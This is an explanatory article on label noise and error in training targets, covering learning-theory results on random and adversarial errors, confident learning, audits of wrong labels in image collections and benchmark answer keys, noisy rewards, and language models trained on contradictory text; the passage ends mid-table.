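# Why learning systems struggle to separate good information from bad: label noise, user input and checking truth without an answer key

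## Training targets and the kinds of error in them

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The best-known of these programs are neural networks. A neural network holds a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for each input. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to move the outputs towards a target. It does this by lowering the loss, a single number that measures the distance between output and target.

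The training target is whatever answer the data contain, and it may be wrong because someone labelling photographs clicked the wrong box or a web page gave a false date. The ground truth is the correct answer, and label noise is the difference between the recorded targets and the ground truth. Training uses only the recorded targets. The harm from label noise depends heavily on its pattern. Random errors, which occur independently from one example to the next, tend to cancel out over many examples, but the system learns shared errors, which go the same way across many examples.

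### Where the target comes from

In supervised learning, the target is a label that a person or process has attached to each example. Lecture notes from the University of Washington describe the simplest case, binary classification, where the data are pairs (x, y), x is a list of features and y is either −1 or 1. The classifier has to infer the labels of examples it has not seen. The label might be a doctor's diagnosis, or just whether a person clicked on an advertisement.

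Self-supervised learning needs no labellers because the target is a hidden part of the data itself. For a large language model, the target is the next token of a text, which is a word or a piece of one. Almost any text can therefore be used for training, but the target is whatever the author wrote, even where the author was wrong.

In reinforcement learning, the system produces an output without being given a target, a person or a program gives it a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. In the simplest algorithms, the update has the same form as in supervised learning, except that the system's own output replaces the label and the reward acts as a multiplier. If a careless user or a faulty checking program rewards a wrong answer, that answer therefore becomes a target.

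### What a false target does to the loss

The usual loss for classifiers and language models is cross-entropy. For one example it is

L = −ln p(t | x)

where x is the input, t the recorded target, and p(t | x) the probability that the model gives to that target. Take a photograph of a wolf, and a classifier that gives "wolf" a probability of 0.7, "husky" 0.2 and "fox" 0.1. If the recorded label is "wolf", the loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. If a tired labeller has put "husky", the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61.

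The network computes its probabilities from a raw score for each label, and training changes those scores to lower L. The recorded label's score rises in proportion to 1 − p, and every other label's score falls in proportion to its own p. With "wolf" on record, one full-size step raises the probability of "wolf" from 0.70 to 0.79 and lowers the loss from 0.36 to 0.24. With "husky" on record, the same step raises "husky" from 0.20 to 0.50, lowers "wolf" from 0.70 to 0.39, and lowers the loss from 1.61 to 0.69. The loss falls in both cases because the formula uses only the recorded label, not the ground truth. The false label's score rises more here (0.8 against 0.3) because the change grows with the gap between the model's prediction and the target. Real training takes far smaller steps and averages over many examples, so one wrong label seldom matters, but a pattern of them can.

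It would be convenient if a high loss were a sign of a false target. Often it is, as with the husky. But a high loss means only that the model gave the target a low probability, and there is more than one reason for that. In March 2019 Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan. Imagine a language model trained on text from 2018. After "the capital of Kazakhstan is", it might give "Nur-Sultan" a probability of 0.0001, and "Karaganda", another Kazakh city, the same. The loss is 9.2 in both cases. The first sentence is news and the second is a mistake, and no arithmetic on the two losses will separate them. (In 2022 the country changed the name back, so the news became a mistake in its turn.)

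This ambiguity is a problem for any rule that chooses what to learn by how surprising it is. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a Google design that updates a memory while the model is running. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 explainer in Transformer, a small module changes its own weights whenever something unexpected comes in. News and "Karaganda" would both trigger that change. A rule that favours agreement with what the model already holds has the opposite fault. The trade publication Search Engine Journal infers that a newer Google method, which filters its own practice material before learning from it, will favour facts that are consistent across sources. If that inference is right, the filter would resist both an isolated falsehood and the first true report of a change. Telling the two apart takes evidence from outside the loss, such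 as a second source or a test of the claim.

### Kinds of label noise

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) uses the example of a customs official who has to learn to recognise smugglers on sight. During a training period, the staff search every traveller and record whether each one is a smuggler, and the official works out a rule from visible features such as hairstyle and nervousness. The searches sometimes go wrong, and in different ways.

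Noise is random (also "uniform" or "symmetric") if every record has the same probability η of being wrong, whoever the traveller is, as when a clerk occasionally makes a slip of the pen. It is class-dependent if the error rate depends on the true answer. Searchers are more likely to miss well-hidden contraband than to find contraband that isn't there, so records of smugglers are wrong more often than records of innocent travellers. Noise is input-dependent if the rate depends on the features themselves, for example if searchers wave through people in expensive suits. It is adversarial (also called "malicious error") if someone chooses which records to falsify, and how, so as to do the most damage, as a smuggling ring might after bribing the clerk.

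Random noise is the mildest, and the reason takes one line. Write the true label as y, equal to +1 for a smuggler and −1 otherwise, and suppose that each record flips with probability η. The average recorded label for travellers whose true label is y is then

(1 − η)·y + η·(−y) = (1 − 2η)·y

Randomly flipping fewer than half the labels weakens the average signal but doesn't reverse it. With 30% flipped, the signal has 0.4 of its clean strength, and with 45% it has 0.1. At 50% the labels are no better than coin tosses and no signal remains. Above 50%, the labels favour the wrong answer.

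A learner can use this only if it works with averages. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* describes an algorithm that starts with a long list of conditions and strikes out any that a positive example violates. One mislabelled example can strike out conditions that belong in the rule, and the algorithm cannot restore them. An algorithm that first estimates how often each condition fails does much better. When an estimate depends on the label, a true frequency P appears in the noisy data as η + (1 − 2η)·P, where η is the noise rate, so anyone who knows η can solve for P.

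Class-dependent noise has a similar form, with 1 − η₊ − η₋ in place of 1 − 2η, where η₊ and η₋ are the error rates for the two classes. With this kind of noise, though, following the majority label can give the wrong answer. Suppose that searchers miss 60% of smugglers and wrongly accuse 1% of innocent people. Someone who looks like a smuggler is then recorded as one 40% of the time, so a rule that follows the majority of records clears everybody. The wide gap between 40% and 1% still separates the two groups, so an official could set the cutoff at 20% instead of 50%, but would have no reason to do so without knowing about the missed searches.

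### How much extra data random noise costs

Angluin and Laird turn the shrinking signal into a number of examples. Suppose the official has a list of N candidate rules, one of which is correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest records. A rule that is wrong about a share d of travellers disagrees with the noisy records at the rate

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees at the rate η. Any rule with an error above ε therefore stands at least ε(1 − 2η) higher, and the official needs enough travellers for that gap to show through chance variation. Chance variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a signal ten times weaker needs a hundred times the data. The bound is

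m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

where m is the number of examples and δ the risk of failure that the official will accept. In Angluin and Laird's illustration the official wants to be right 80% of the time and wants 98% confidence of getting there, which makes ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02. With a thousand candidate rules the formula gives these figures:

| Share of records flipped | Signal left (1 − 2η) | Travellers that suffice | Multiple of the first row |
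|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 576 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 900 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1,600 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 3,598 | 6.25 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 14,392 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 57,565 | 100 |

These numbers are sufficient, but smaller ones may be too. Laird later found a better bound, in which m grows with 1/ε rather than 1/ε². If the records were certain to be clean, the official could take any rule that agrees with all of them, and 55 travellers would be enough. But that method tolerates no errors, because a single false record can mean that no rule agrees with every record.

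The official does not need to know η beforehand, because in this case a learner can estimate the error rate of its own data without an answer key. The correct rule disagrees with the records at the rate η and every other rule disagrees more, so the lowest disagreement rate on the list is an estimate of η. Angluin and Laird's procedure starts with the bound η < 1/4, tests it against that minimum, and raises it to 3/8, 7/16 and so on if the test fails.

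It can do so because the theorem assumes a lot. The flips are independent of each other and of the traveller, and they affect fewer than half of the records. The features are accurate, and the travellers in training come from the same population as those the official will meet later. The correct rule is on a finite list, though Laird extended the result to infinite families of rules whose Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of their flexibility, is finite. The theorem limits the number of examples needed but not the computing time, and Angluin and Laird prove that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally intractable even when the rules are very simple.

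Real data most obviously break the assumption that the chance of a wrong label doesn't depend on the item. Angluin and Laird give a counterexample with two kinds of item, a and b, both truly positive. Item a turns up 10% of the time and its label is wrong with probability 0.6; item b turns up 90% of the time and its label is wrong with probability 0.48. The average error rate is 49.2%, just under half. The correct rule ("both are positive") therefore disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while the false rule "only b is positive" disagrees with 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 47.2%. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will tend to choose the false one, and more data makes that more certain. This happens because most of the labels on a share the same error, not because the average error rate is too high.

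### When someone chooses the errors

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, study the worst case, in which an adversary replaces each training example with probability β. The adversary knows the correct rule and the learning algorithm's current state, has unlimited computing power, and can invent both the features and the label. Kearns and Li show that no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε once β reaches ε/(1 + ε). For ε = 5%, that is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8% of the examples.

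The proof describes two worlds that produce identical data. In both, people with false-bottomed trunks are always smugglers. In world A, people with violin cases are also smugglers and people with golf bags are innocent. In world B, people with golf bags are smugglers and people with violin cases are innocent. Of the real smugglers, 95% have trunks, and the other 5% have violin cases (in A) or golf bags (in B). The adversary adds golfers to the record of smugglers in world A and violinists in world B. If the adversary controls one record in 21, or 4.8%, the official sees the same thing in either world. Out of 21 recorded smugglers, on average 19 have trunks, one has a violin case and one has a golf bag. The adversary corrupts the record of innocent travellers in the same way. Whichever rule the official chooses is wrong about 5% of the real smugglers in one of the two worlds, and collecting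 more records doesn't help because the proportions stay the same.

Random flips in 30% of the labels require about six times the data, while 4.8% of well-chosen errors can make the goal unreachable with any amount of data. The two theorems do not conflict, because they concern different guarantees. Angluin and Laird assume a particular kind of error and work out how many examples are needed. Kearns and Li make no assumption about the errors and require a guarantee that holds for every distribution of examples, including the difficult one used in the proof. Their limit applies to any family of rules that contains two overlapping rules like those in the story, which includes every family they study. A data set with 5% bad entries may still be useful, however. Kearns and Li also prove that choosing a rule with close to the fewest disagreements works, given enough data, as long as the malicious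 share stays below ε/4, or 1.25% in this example.

Ordinary human error falls somewhere between the cases the two theorems cover. It isn't deliberate, but people who share a misconception give the same wrong answer, so to a learner their errors look more like the labels on item a than like random mistakes.

### How a user's words reach a model

What chatbot users type can shape a model, though they seldom think of themselves as labellers. The effect of a false statement depends on how it reaches the model.

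User input reaches a model most directly through the context, the text the model reads while it composes a reply. If a user insists on something false, the claim can affect every answer in that conversation without changing the model's weights. Good advice in the context doesn't change the weights either. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a model may work out from a user's comment how to improve its last answer, but that the improvement disappears once the comment is no longer in the context. Many assistants also keep a stored memory. Transformer's explainer describes how Anthropic's assistant Claude saves information from chats in a separate database and consults it later, much like an attached file. A false note in such a memory can come back in later conversations with the same user, but it does not alter the model that other people use.

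The remaining routes change the model's weights. A developer can add chat transcripts to the training text for a later model, which turns the user's false sentence into a series of next-word targets. The developer can also turn ratings and reactions into a reward. Both normally happen in large batches, some time after the chat. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) shows how to tell whether a fact is in the weights or only in the text shown to the model. Its test trains a model on twenty facts, one after another, and then asks about them without showing them again, so a correct answer can only come from the weights.

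Most deployed assistants do not change their weights during a chat, and sources from June and December 2026 still describe them this way. In June, *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) called language models "largely static after their initial deployment". In December, Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reported that the models companies use do not learn continuously and need the same guidance repeatedly, though the article profiles a start-up that sells a remedy. Neither source is a survey of products, but they agree, and there are good reasons for the practice. New training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Transformer adds that bad actors could easily corrupt a model that updated on every user's feedback. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) gives an administrative reason: benchmark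 reports, safety reviews and sign-offs all refer to one particular file of weights, and no longer apply when that file changes.

Several groups want to change this. Behrouz and Hashemi propose a "sleep" phase, in which a model stops taking input, moves what it recently learned into longer-lasting weights, and then rehearses on examples it generates itself. Search Engine Journal reports that the experiments used open models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and supplied the new facts as documents, not conversations, and that Google has announced no product. SEAL, described in MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, has a model write its own training material from new input and update its weights on that material. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (2026) offers a way to keep text classifiers current without ground-truth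 labels. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory automatically retrains open models on feedback from its customers' applications, while people keep control of the process.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) is the most direct test of learning from users. Small language models shopped or handled customer requests for simulated users by day, and each night they trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. In one version, the judge was a separate model that read only the request and the user's reaction. It counted polite resignation as approval, and three of the five models that learned from it collapsed after the first night. In a customer-service setting, a later version of the judge interpreted reactions correctly, but the customers could not see whether the system had done what they asked, and 80% of the attempts the judge accepted were failures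 for which the customer had said thank you. Over 97 two-week runs in the shopping setting, a higher share of failures among the accepted attempts strongly predicted a worse final model (a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). The users were simulated and the models tiny, so the exact figures may not carry over to large assistants. But misplaced thanks are a shared error, because they nearly always count a failure as a success.

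## Wrong labels in image collections and benchmark answer keys

A customer's misplaced thanks can mislead a learner because nobody has recorded whether the request succeeded. Image collections and benchmarks come with recorded answers, but those answers can also be wrong. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an answer key, which researchers use to compare systems. Developers try to keep its test set out of training so that a good score reflects skill rather than recall. A wrong label in the test set can change which system people prefer, and they may never notice because they would check against that same test set.

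### The audit of ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. Reading every label would have cost too much, so they used a program based on a method called confident learning to flag suspicious labels, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace to check them. A worker saw the item next to clear examples of the recorded class and of the class the program suggested, and chose one of the two, "both" or "neither". Five workers judged each item separately, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three supported it. In the two largest collections, QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, the workers checked only a random sample of the flagged items.

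| Collection | Contents | Items flagged | Share of checked flags confirmed | Share of all labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs of objects | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
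| QuickDraw | doodles | 6,825,383 | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 533,249 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

The average error rate is 3.3%, but this counts several kinds of error. Of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet, 1,428 are photographs where most workers preferred the suggested label to the original. Both labels apply in another 597, neither applies in 293, and the workers reached no majority on the remaining 598.

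These rates are lower bounds, because the workers saw only flagged items. To find out how much the program had missed, experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet photographs, just over half of them unflagged. They spent 67 seconds on each, compared with five for the Mechanical Turk workers, and found faults in 41% of the flagged photographs and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since the program had left 89% of the collection unflagged, the auditors concluded that the true error rate was closer to 20% than to 6%. The 20% figure depends on how errors are defined, because in more than half of the faulty unflagged photographs, the recorded label was correct but a second label also applied.

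### Confident learning in a small example

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method for finding wrong labels that needs only the recorded labels and a model's predicted probabilities, with no verified answers. For example, it could be applied to ten photographs, five labelled "husky" and five labelled "wolf".

The probabilities have to be out-of-sample, meaning the model that predicts a photograph's class has not trained on that photograph. Northcutt and colleagues split the collection into four parts, train on three, predict the fourth, and repeat until they have predictions for all four. Suppose the photographs labelled "husky" get husky probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, and those labelled "wolf" get wolf probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1.

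Each class then gets its own threshold, which is the average probability the model gives that class across the photographs labelled with it. The threshold is 0.70 for huskies and 0.52 for wolves. The model is less confident about wolves, so a photograph needs a lower probability to count as a wolf than as a husky.

The next step is to count. A photograph is a probable husky if its husky probability reaches 0.70 and a probable wolf if its wolf probability reaches 0.52. (With more than two classes a photograph can pass several thresholds, and the highest probability decides.)

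| | Probably husky | Probably wolf | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "husky" | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Labelled "wolf" | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The uncounted photograph has a wolf probability of 0.4 and a husky probability of 0.6, and reaches neither threshold. Since 0.4 isn't far below what this model gives an ordinary wolf, the evidence against the wolf label is weak. A simpler rule that always picks the more probable class would treat the photograph as a husky mislabelled as a wolf.

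Scaling each row up to its full five photographs turns the 1 and 3 in the second row into 1.25 and 3.75. The two cells where label and estimate disagree then add up to 2.25 photographs out of ten, an estimated error rate of 22.5%. The last step, pruning, removes the two photographs in those cells. The 2021 audit used a variant that scores every item by the probability of its recorded label minus that of the strongest alternative, then selects the lowest-scoring items, as many as the estimated error rate implies. Here it would select the same two photographs, which both score −0.8. A new model can then train on the remaining photographs, with huskies weighted by 1.31 and wolves by 1.27 to make up for the pruning.

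Northcutt and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. The model's probabilities may be inaccurate, as long as the inaccuracy doesn't push them across a threshold. The noise must also be purely class-dependent, meaning that the chance of each wrong label depends only on the image's true class. Leopard images may be mislabeled "jaguar" more often than "bathtub", but every leopard image must have the same chance of being mislabeled "jaguar".

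### Why networks learn the rule before the exceptions

The method relies on out-of-sample probabilities because a neural network can learn almost any labels, including random ones. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, 2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained ordinary image networks on them. One network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, about the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, a network learned 95.2% of roughly a million random labels. Training took only moderately longer than with the true labels. Once a network has memorised its training set, the loss is near zero for true and false labels alike, so it no longer helps to find the false ones.

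The loss is more informative earlier in training. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network for a single pass through the data from each of 100 different starting points. With real images, the network got many examples consistently right or consistently wrong across the runs. With random noise in place of the images, the examples differed in difficulty by no more than chance would produce. Arpit and colleagues conclude that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise. A husky labelled "wolf" doesn't fit the pattern, so for a while the network predicts "husky" and the loss on that photograph stays high. The researchers also found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, can hinder memorisation without harming what the network learns from real data.

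What a network memorises about random labels also seems to carry over poorly to new images. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that had perfectly memorised the same random labels still disagreed substantially on images they had not seen, whereas they would have agreed if they had learned a shared rule.

If the errors are random, a network can learn even when most of its training labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) gave each MNIST image its correct label once and a random digit 100 times. About ten of the random labels are right by luck, so the correct digit appears about 11 times out of 101 and each wrong digit about ten times. A network trained on these labels still classified 91% of clean test images correctly. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed above 85% with ten random labels for each clean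 one. The wrong labels roughly cancel and leave a weak correct signal, as in the (1 − 2η) result.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) shows that, with K classes, suitable networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow if wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes and make up less than (K − 1)/K of all labels. Below that limit, the correct label is still more common than any single wrong one. The limit is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten, so the MNIST experiment, with 89% wrong labels, was just below the ten-class limit.

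Tolerating wrong labels requires more data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty. The errors also can't all favor the same wrong answer. When they skewed the wrong labels towards one digit, accuracy stayed high until that digit became nearly as common as the correct one, then fell.

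### What low-loss selection discards and keeps

Some methods filter examples early in training, treating those with the lowest loss as clean and ignoring the rest. This is called small-loss selection. Co-Teaching, for example, trains two networks together, and each chooses low-loss examples for the other. Northcutt and colleagues compared it with their own method, confident learning, which similarly flags labels to which a model gives a low probability. Both approaches can fail in two ways.

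Methods that filter out suspect labels can also discard examples that are correct but unusual. In the 2021 audit, the program flagged a correctly labelled aeroplane because the picture was taken from inside the cockpit. It also flagged a close-up of part of an old sewing machine. On average across the ten collections, only 51% of the checked flags were real errors. In CIFAR-10, the workers upheld the recorded label for 221 of the 275 flagged images, so deleting every flagged image would have removed about four good labels for each bad one. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors that confident learning reports and those that people recognise. The audit's figures are credible because people checked the flagged examples, a step that small-loss selection lacks.

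More seriously, these methods keep errors that follow a pattern. Suppose that 80% of the huskies photographed in snow have the label "wolf". A network that fits these data will give a husky in snow a wolf probability of about 0.8. The false labels then have a loss of 0.22, and the true labels on the other 20% have a loss of 1.61. Selection by loss keeps the false labels and discards the true ones, which makes the collection worse. Out-of-sample prediction doesn't help, because the photographs used for training contain the same error. Stopping early doesn't help either if "snow means wolf" is one of the simple patterns that the network learns first.

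ImageNet seems to contain errors of this kind. The auditors scored 34 models on its test photographs and found that correcting the labels left the ranking largely unchanged. They then ranked the models on only the mislabelled photographs for which the workers had agreed on a better label. Correcting these labels moved NASNet, a large network, from first place to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 from last to first. A network can't predict random mistakes on photographs it has never seen, so if large networks reproduce the wrong labels more often than small ones, those labels probably follow a pattern that is also present in the training data.

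Rolnick and colleagues had found the opposite, that larger networks coped better with random labels. The two results are compatible, because a larger network can average out random errors and still has the capacity to learn shared ones. The auditors also mention another possible cause, that designers may have chosen the features of newer, larger networks because they scored well on these same flawed labels.

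The size of the reversal calls for some caution because the auditors had used a ResNet-50 to flag the photographs. Their sample therefore consists of cases where that network disagreed with the recorded label and people agreed with the network. This favours similar networks, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th place to second. To test how common such photographs have to be before they affect the choice of model, the auditors removed correctly labelled photographs from the test set at random, which raised the mislabelled share from its initial 2.9%. At about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, but the original labels still favoured ResNet-50, so someone with only those labels would have chosen the worse model.

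### Answer keys written by experts

Newer benchmarks for language models need specialists to write and check their answers. Three audits in 2026 found that specialists make many mistakes too.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks taken from real reports of problems in open-source software. Its answer key is a set of automated tests that the model does not see. OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024 from 1,699 candidate tasks, after three software engineers had reviewed each one to weed out unfair tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-checked every problem they reported.

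They judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks to be faulty. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the solution that the task description had left open. One task is to change a program that draws diagrams of code, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which is not named in the description. A correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description, and the remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

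The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks. It amounts to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the other 362 may contain more. Because the audit started from tasks that a model often failed, it was more likely to find tests that reject good solutions than tests that accept bad ones.

OpenAI also found that models had been exposed to some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter that the description did not specify, but the model's written reasoning included it, drawn from the software's release notes. Exposure to the answers had raised the score without improving programming skill, much as reproducing labelling errors raised NASNet's score on the mislabelled photographs. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations of models, now marks the benchmark as "Flawed"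 on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI initially recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited it in July. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents that could run the tests and read the project's code investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

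This audit also found tests that are too easy to pass. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose "low coverage" as the main fault, meaning that an incomplete solution can pass. The figure for the agents was 4.1%. The best models were by then passing 80.3% of the tasks. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, those models must have passed a good number of broken ones.

The largest correction was to FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems that expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed for Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI had estimated from a second review of a random sample that about one problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026 it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. The corrected version appeared on 12 June.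 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

The estimated error rate for FrontierMath rose from 5% to 42%, and the one for ImageNet from 6% to about 20%, as people searched harder. A low published error rate may therefore only mean that nobody has looked closely. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a second-hand account from a marketing agency, reports that all models scored higher on the corrected FrontierMath while their ranking stayed broadly the same. That would fit an answer key whose errors mostly took deserved points away from every model.

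### Wrong keys as training targets

Developers also train language models on answer keys. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and rewards a match. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such rewards. It cites errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of marked steps in mathematical solutions. In a sample of tasks that turn questions into database queries, 62% had annotation errors.

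Random errors again do less damage than one might expect from their number. In one experiment, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of the questions, and the model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. With 50% reversed, it learned nothing, as the (1 − 2η) result predicts. But a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed with only 30% reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that level.

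Another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey used the model's own wrong answers as references, so the errors resembled those it already tended to make. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of these answers grew, and was 9.0 points lower when they had replaced the whole key. However, 16.4% of the answers chosen as wrong were actually right, because the original key was incomplete or the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

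## Language models trained on text that contradicts itself

Unlike an answer key, the text that language models train on can give several answers to one question. One web page states that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and another explains that it isn't. Both sentences become training targets, so the model has to divide its probability between them.

### Why a next-word predictor copies frequencies

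Suppose that 60% of the texts that raise a question give answer A and 40% give answer B, and that nothing in the preceding words shows which is coming. If the model gives A the probability p, its average loss is

L(p) = −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

Suppose 60% of texts say A, 40% say B, and a model gives A a probability of p. The model's average loss is lowest where 0.6/p equals 0.4/(1 − p), which is at p = 0.6, where the loss is 0.673. At p = 0.9, the average loss is 0.984, because the model does badly on the 40% of texts that say B. Even if A is false, the predictor with the lowest loss still gives it 60%. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves that in every context, the predictor with the lowest cross-entropy gives each continuation exactly its share of the data. Developers can change the shares by choosing which texts to train on, but minimizing the loss can't correct them.

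An image classifier normally reports only its most probable label, so it can be right every time even if many of its training labels were wrong. A language model often picks its words at random according to their probabilities. If it gives claim A a probability of 60% and the contradictory claim B 40%, B appears in two replies out of five. If the model always picks the most probable continuation (greedy decoding), B never appears, even if B is true.

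The 60/40 result holds only if the context gives no hint. If B appears mostly on conspiracy forums, the model can lower its loss by giving B a high probability after text that reads like a forum post and a low one after text that reads like an encyclopedia. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues study a simple version of this in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025). In their data, true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. A one-layer model trained on this data develops an internal signal that separates the two, because the signal helps it predict what comes next.

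Chatbots are also further trained to follow instructions, which hides how often competing claims appeared in the original training text. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test in which a model had to split its answers among several options in given proportions, such as 30/70. For each target, it gave the same answer in over 94% of 200 calls. A chatbot that always answers A may therefore have learned from text in which B was nearly as common.

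### An experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong answers

Language models often favour the true answer when their training text contradicts itself. This may be because the true answer is more common, or because one correct method explains the answers to thousands of problems, whereas scattered mistakes have no shared pattern for a model to learn. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested the second explanation by training small language models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so neither kind was more common.

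One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. In one version of the corpus, the errors were random, so the wrong solution might contain an error in the last step and end in 2x + 11. In another version, all wrong solutions to the same type of problem followed the same false rule. For example, multiplying only the first term in the bracket turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5, giving 2x + 5 as the answer. In both versions, right and wrong solutions had the same format and were equally common.

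### Why comparing answers in pairs misleads

Researchers usually test the trained model on problems that each have the correct solution and one wrong solution, and count how often the model gives the correct one the higher probability. If the errors take many forms, chance level isn't 50%, even though there are only two solutions to compare.

Suppose the wrong solution can take ten equally common forms and the model can't predict which one a given problem will have. A model that only copies frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.50 and each wrong one 0.05. The correct solution is then ten times as likely as any wrong one, so a researcher comparing them in pairs would report 100% accuracy. Yet the model still gives half of its probability to wrong answers, matching their share of the corpus. Two equally common forms of error are enough to produce this result, since each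 would get only 0.25. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) proves the same equal division for a different purpose. If a learner can't distinguish n situations that each call for a different action, it can do no better than divide the probability equally among the n actions.

Krestnikov avoids the problem by listing every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced and adding up their probabilities:

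share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions)

In the example, this gives 0.50 / (0.50 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. For a model that copies frequencies, it stays at 50% no matter how many forms the errors take.

In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov relied on the pairwise test. Replacing one false rule with two, chosen at random for each problem, raised the correct solution's success rate from 47% to 79%, and Krestnikov took this as evidence that models resist inconsistent errors. But the summed share, measured later on the same models, was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two. The increase had come entirely from splitting the false probability in half, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim.

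### Random errors and consistent ones

The table gives results for four model sizes, measured in millions of parameters (the adjustable weights). Each figure is an average over four training runs.

| Parameters | Random errors: pairwise wins | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Consistent rule: share | Consistent rule: share, equal lengths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
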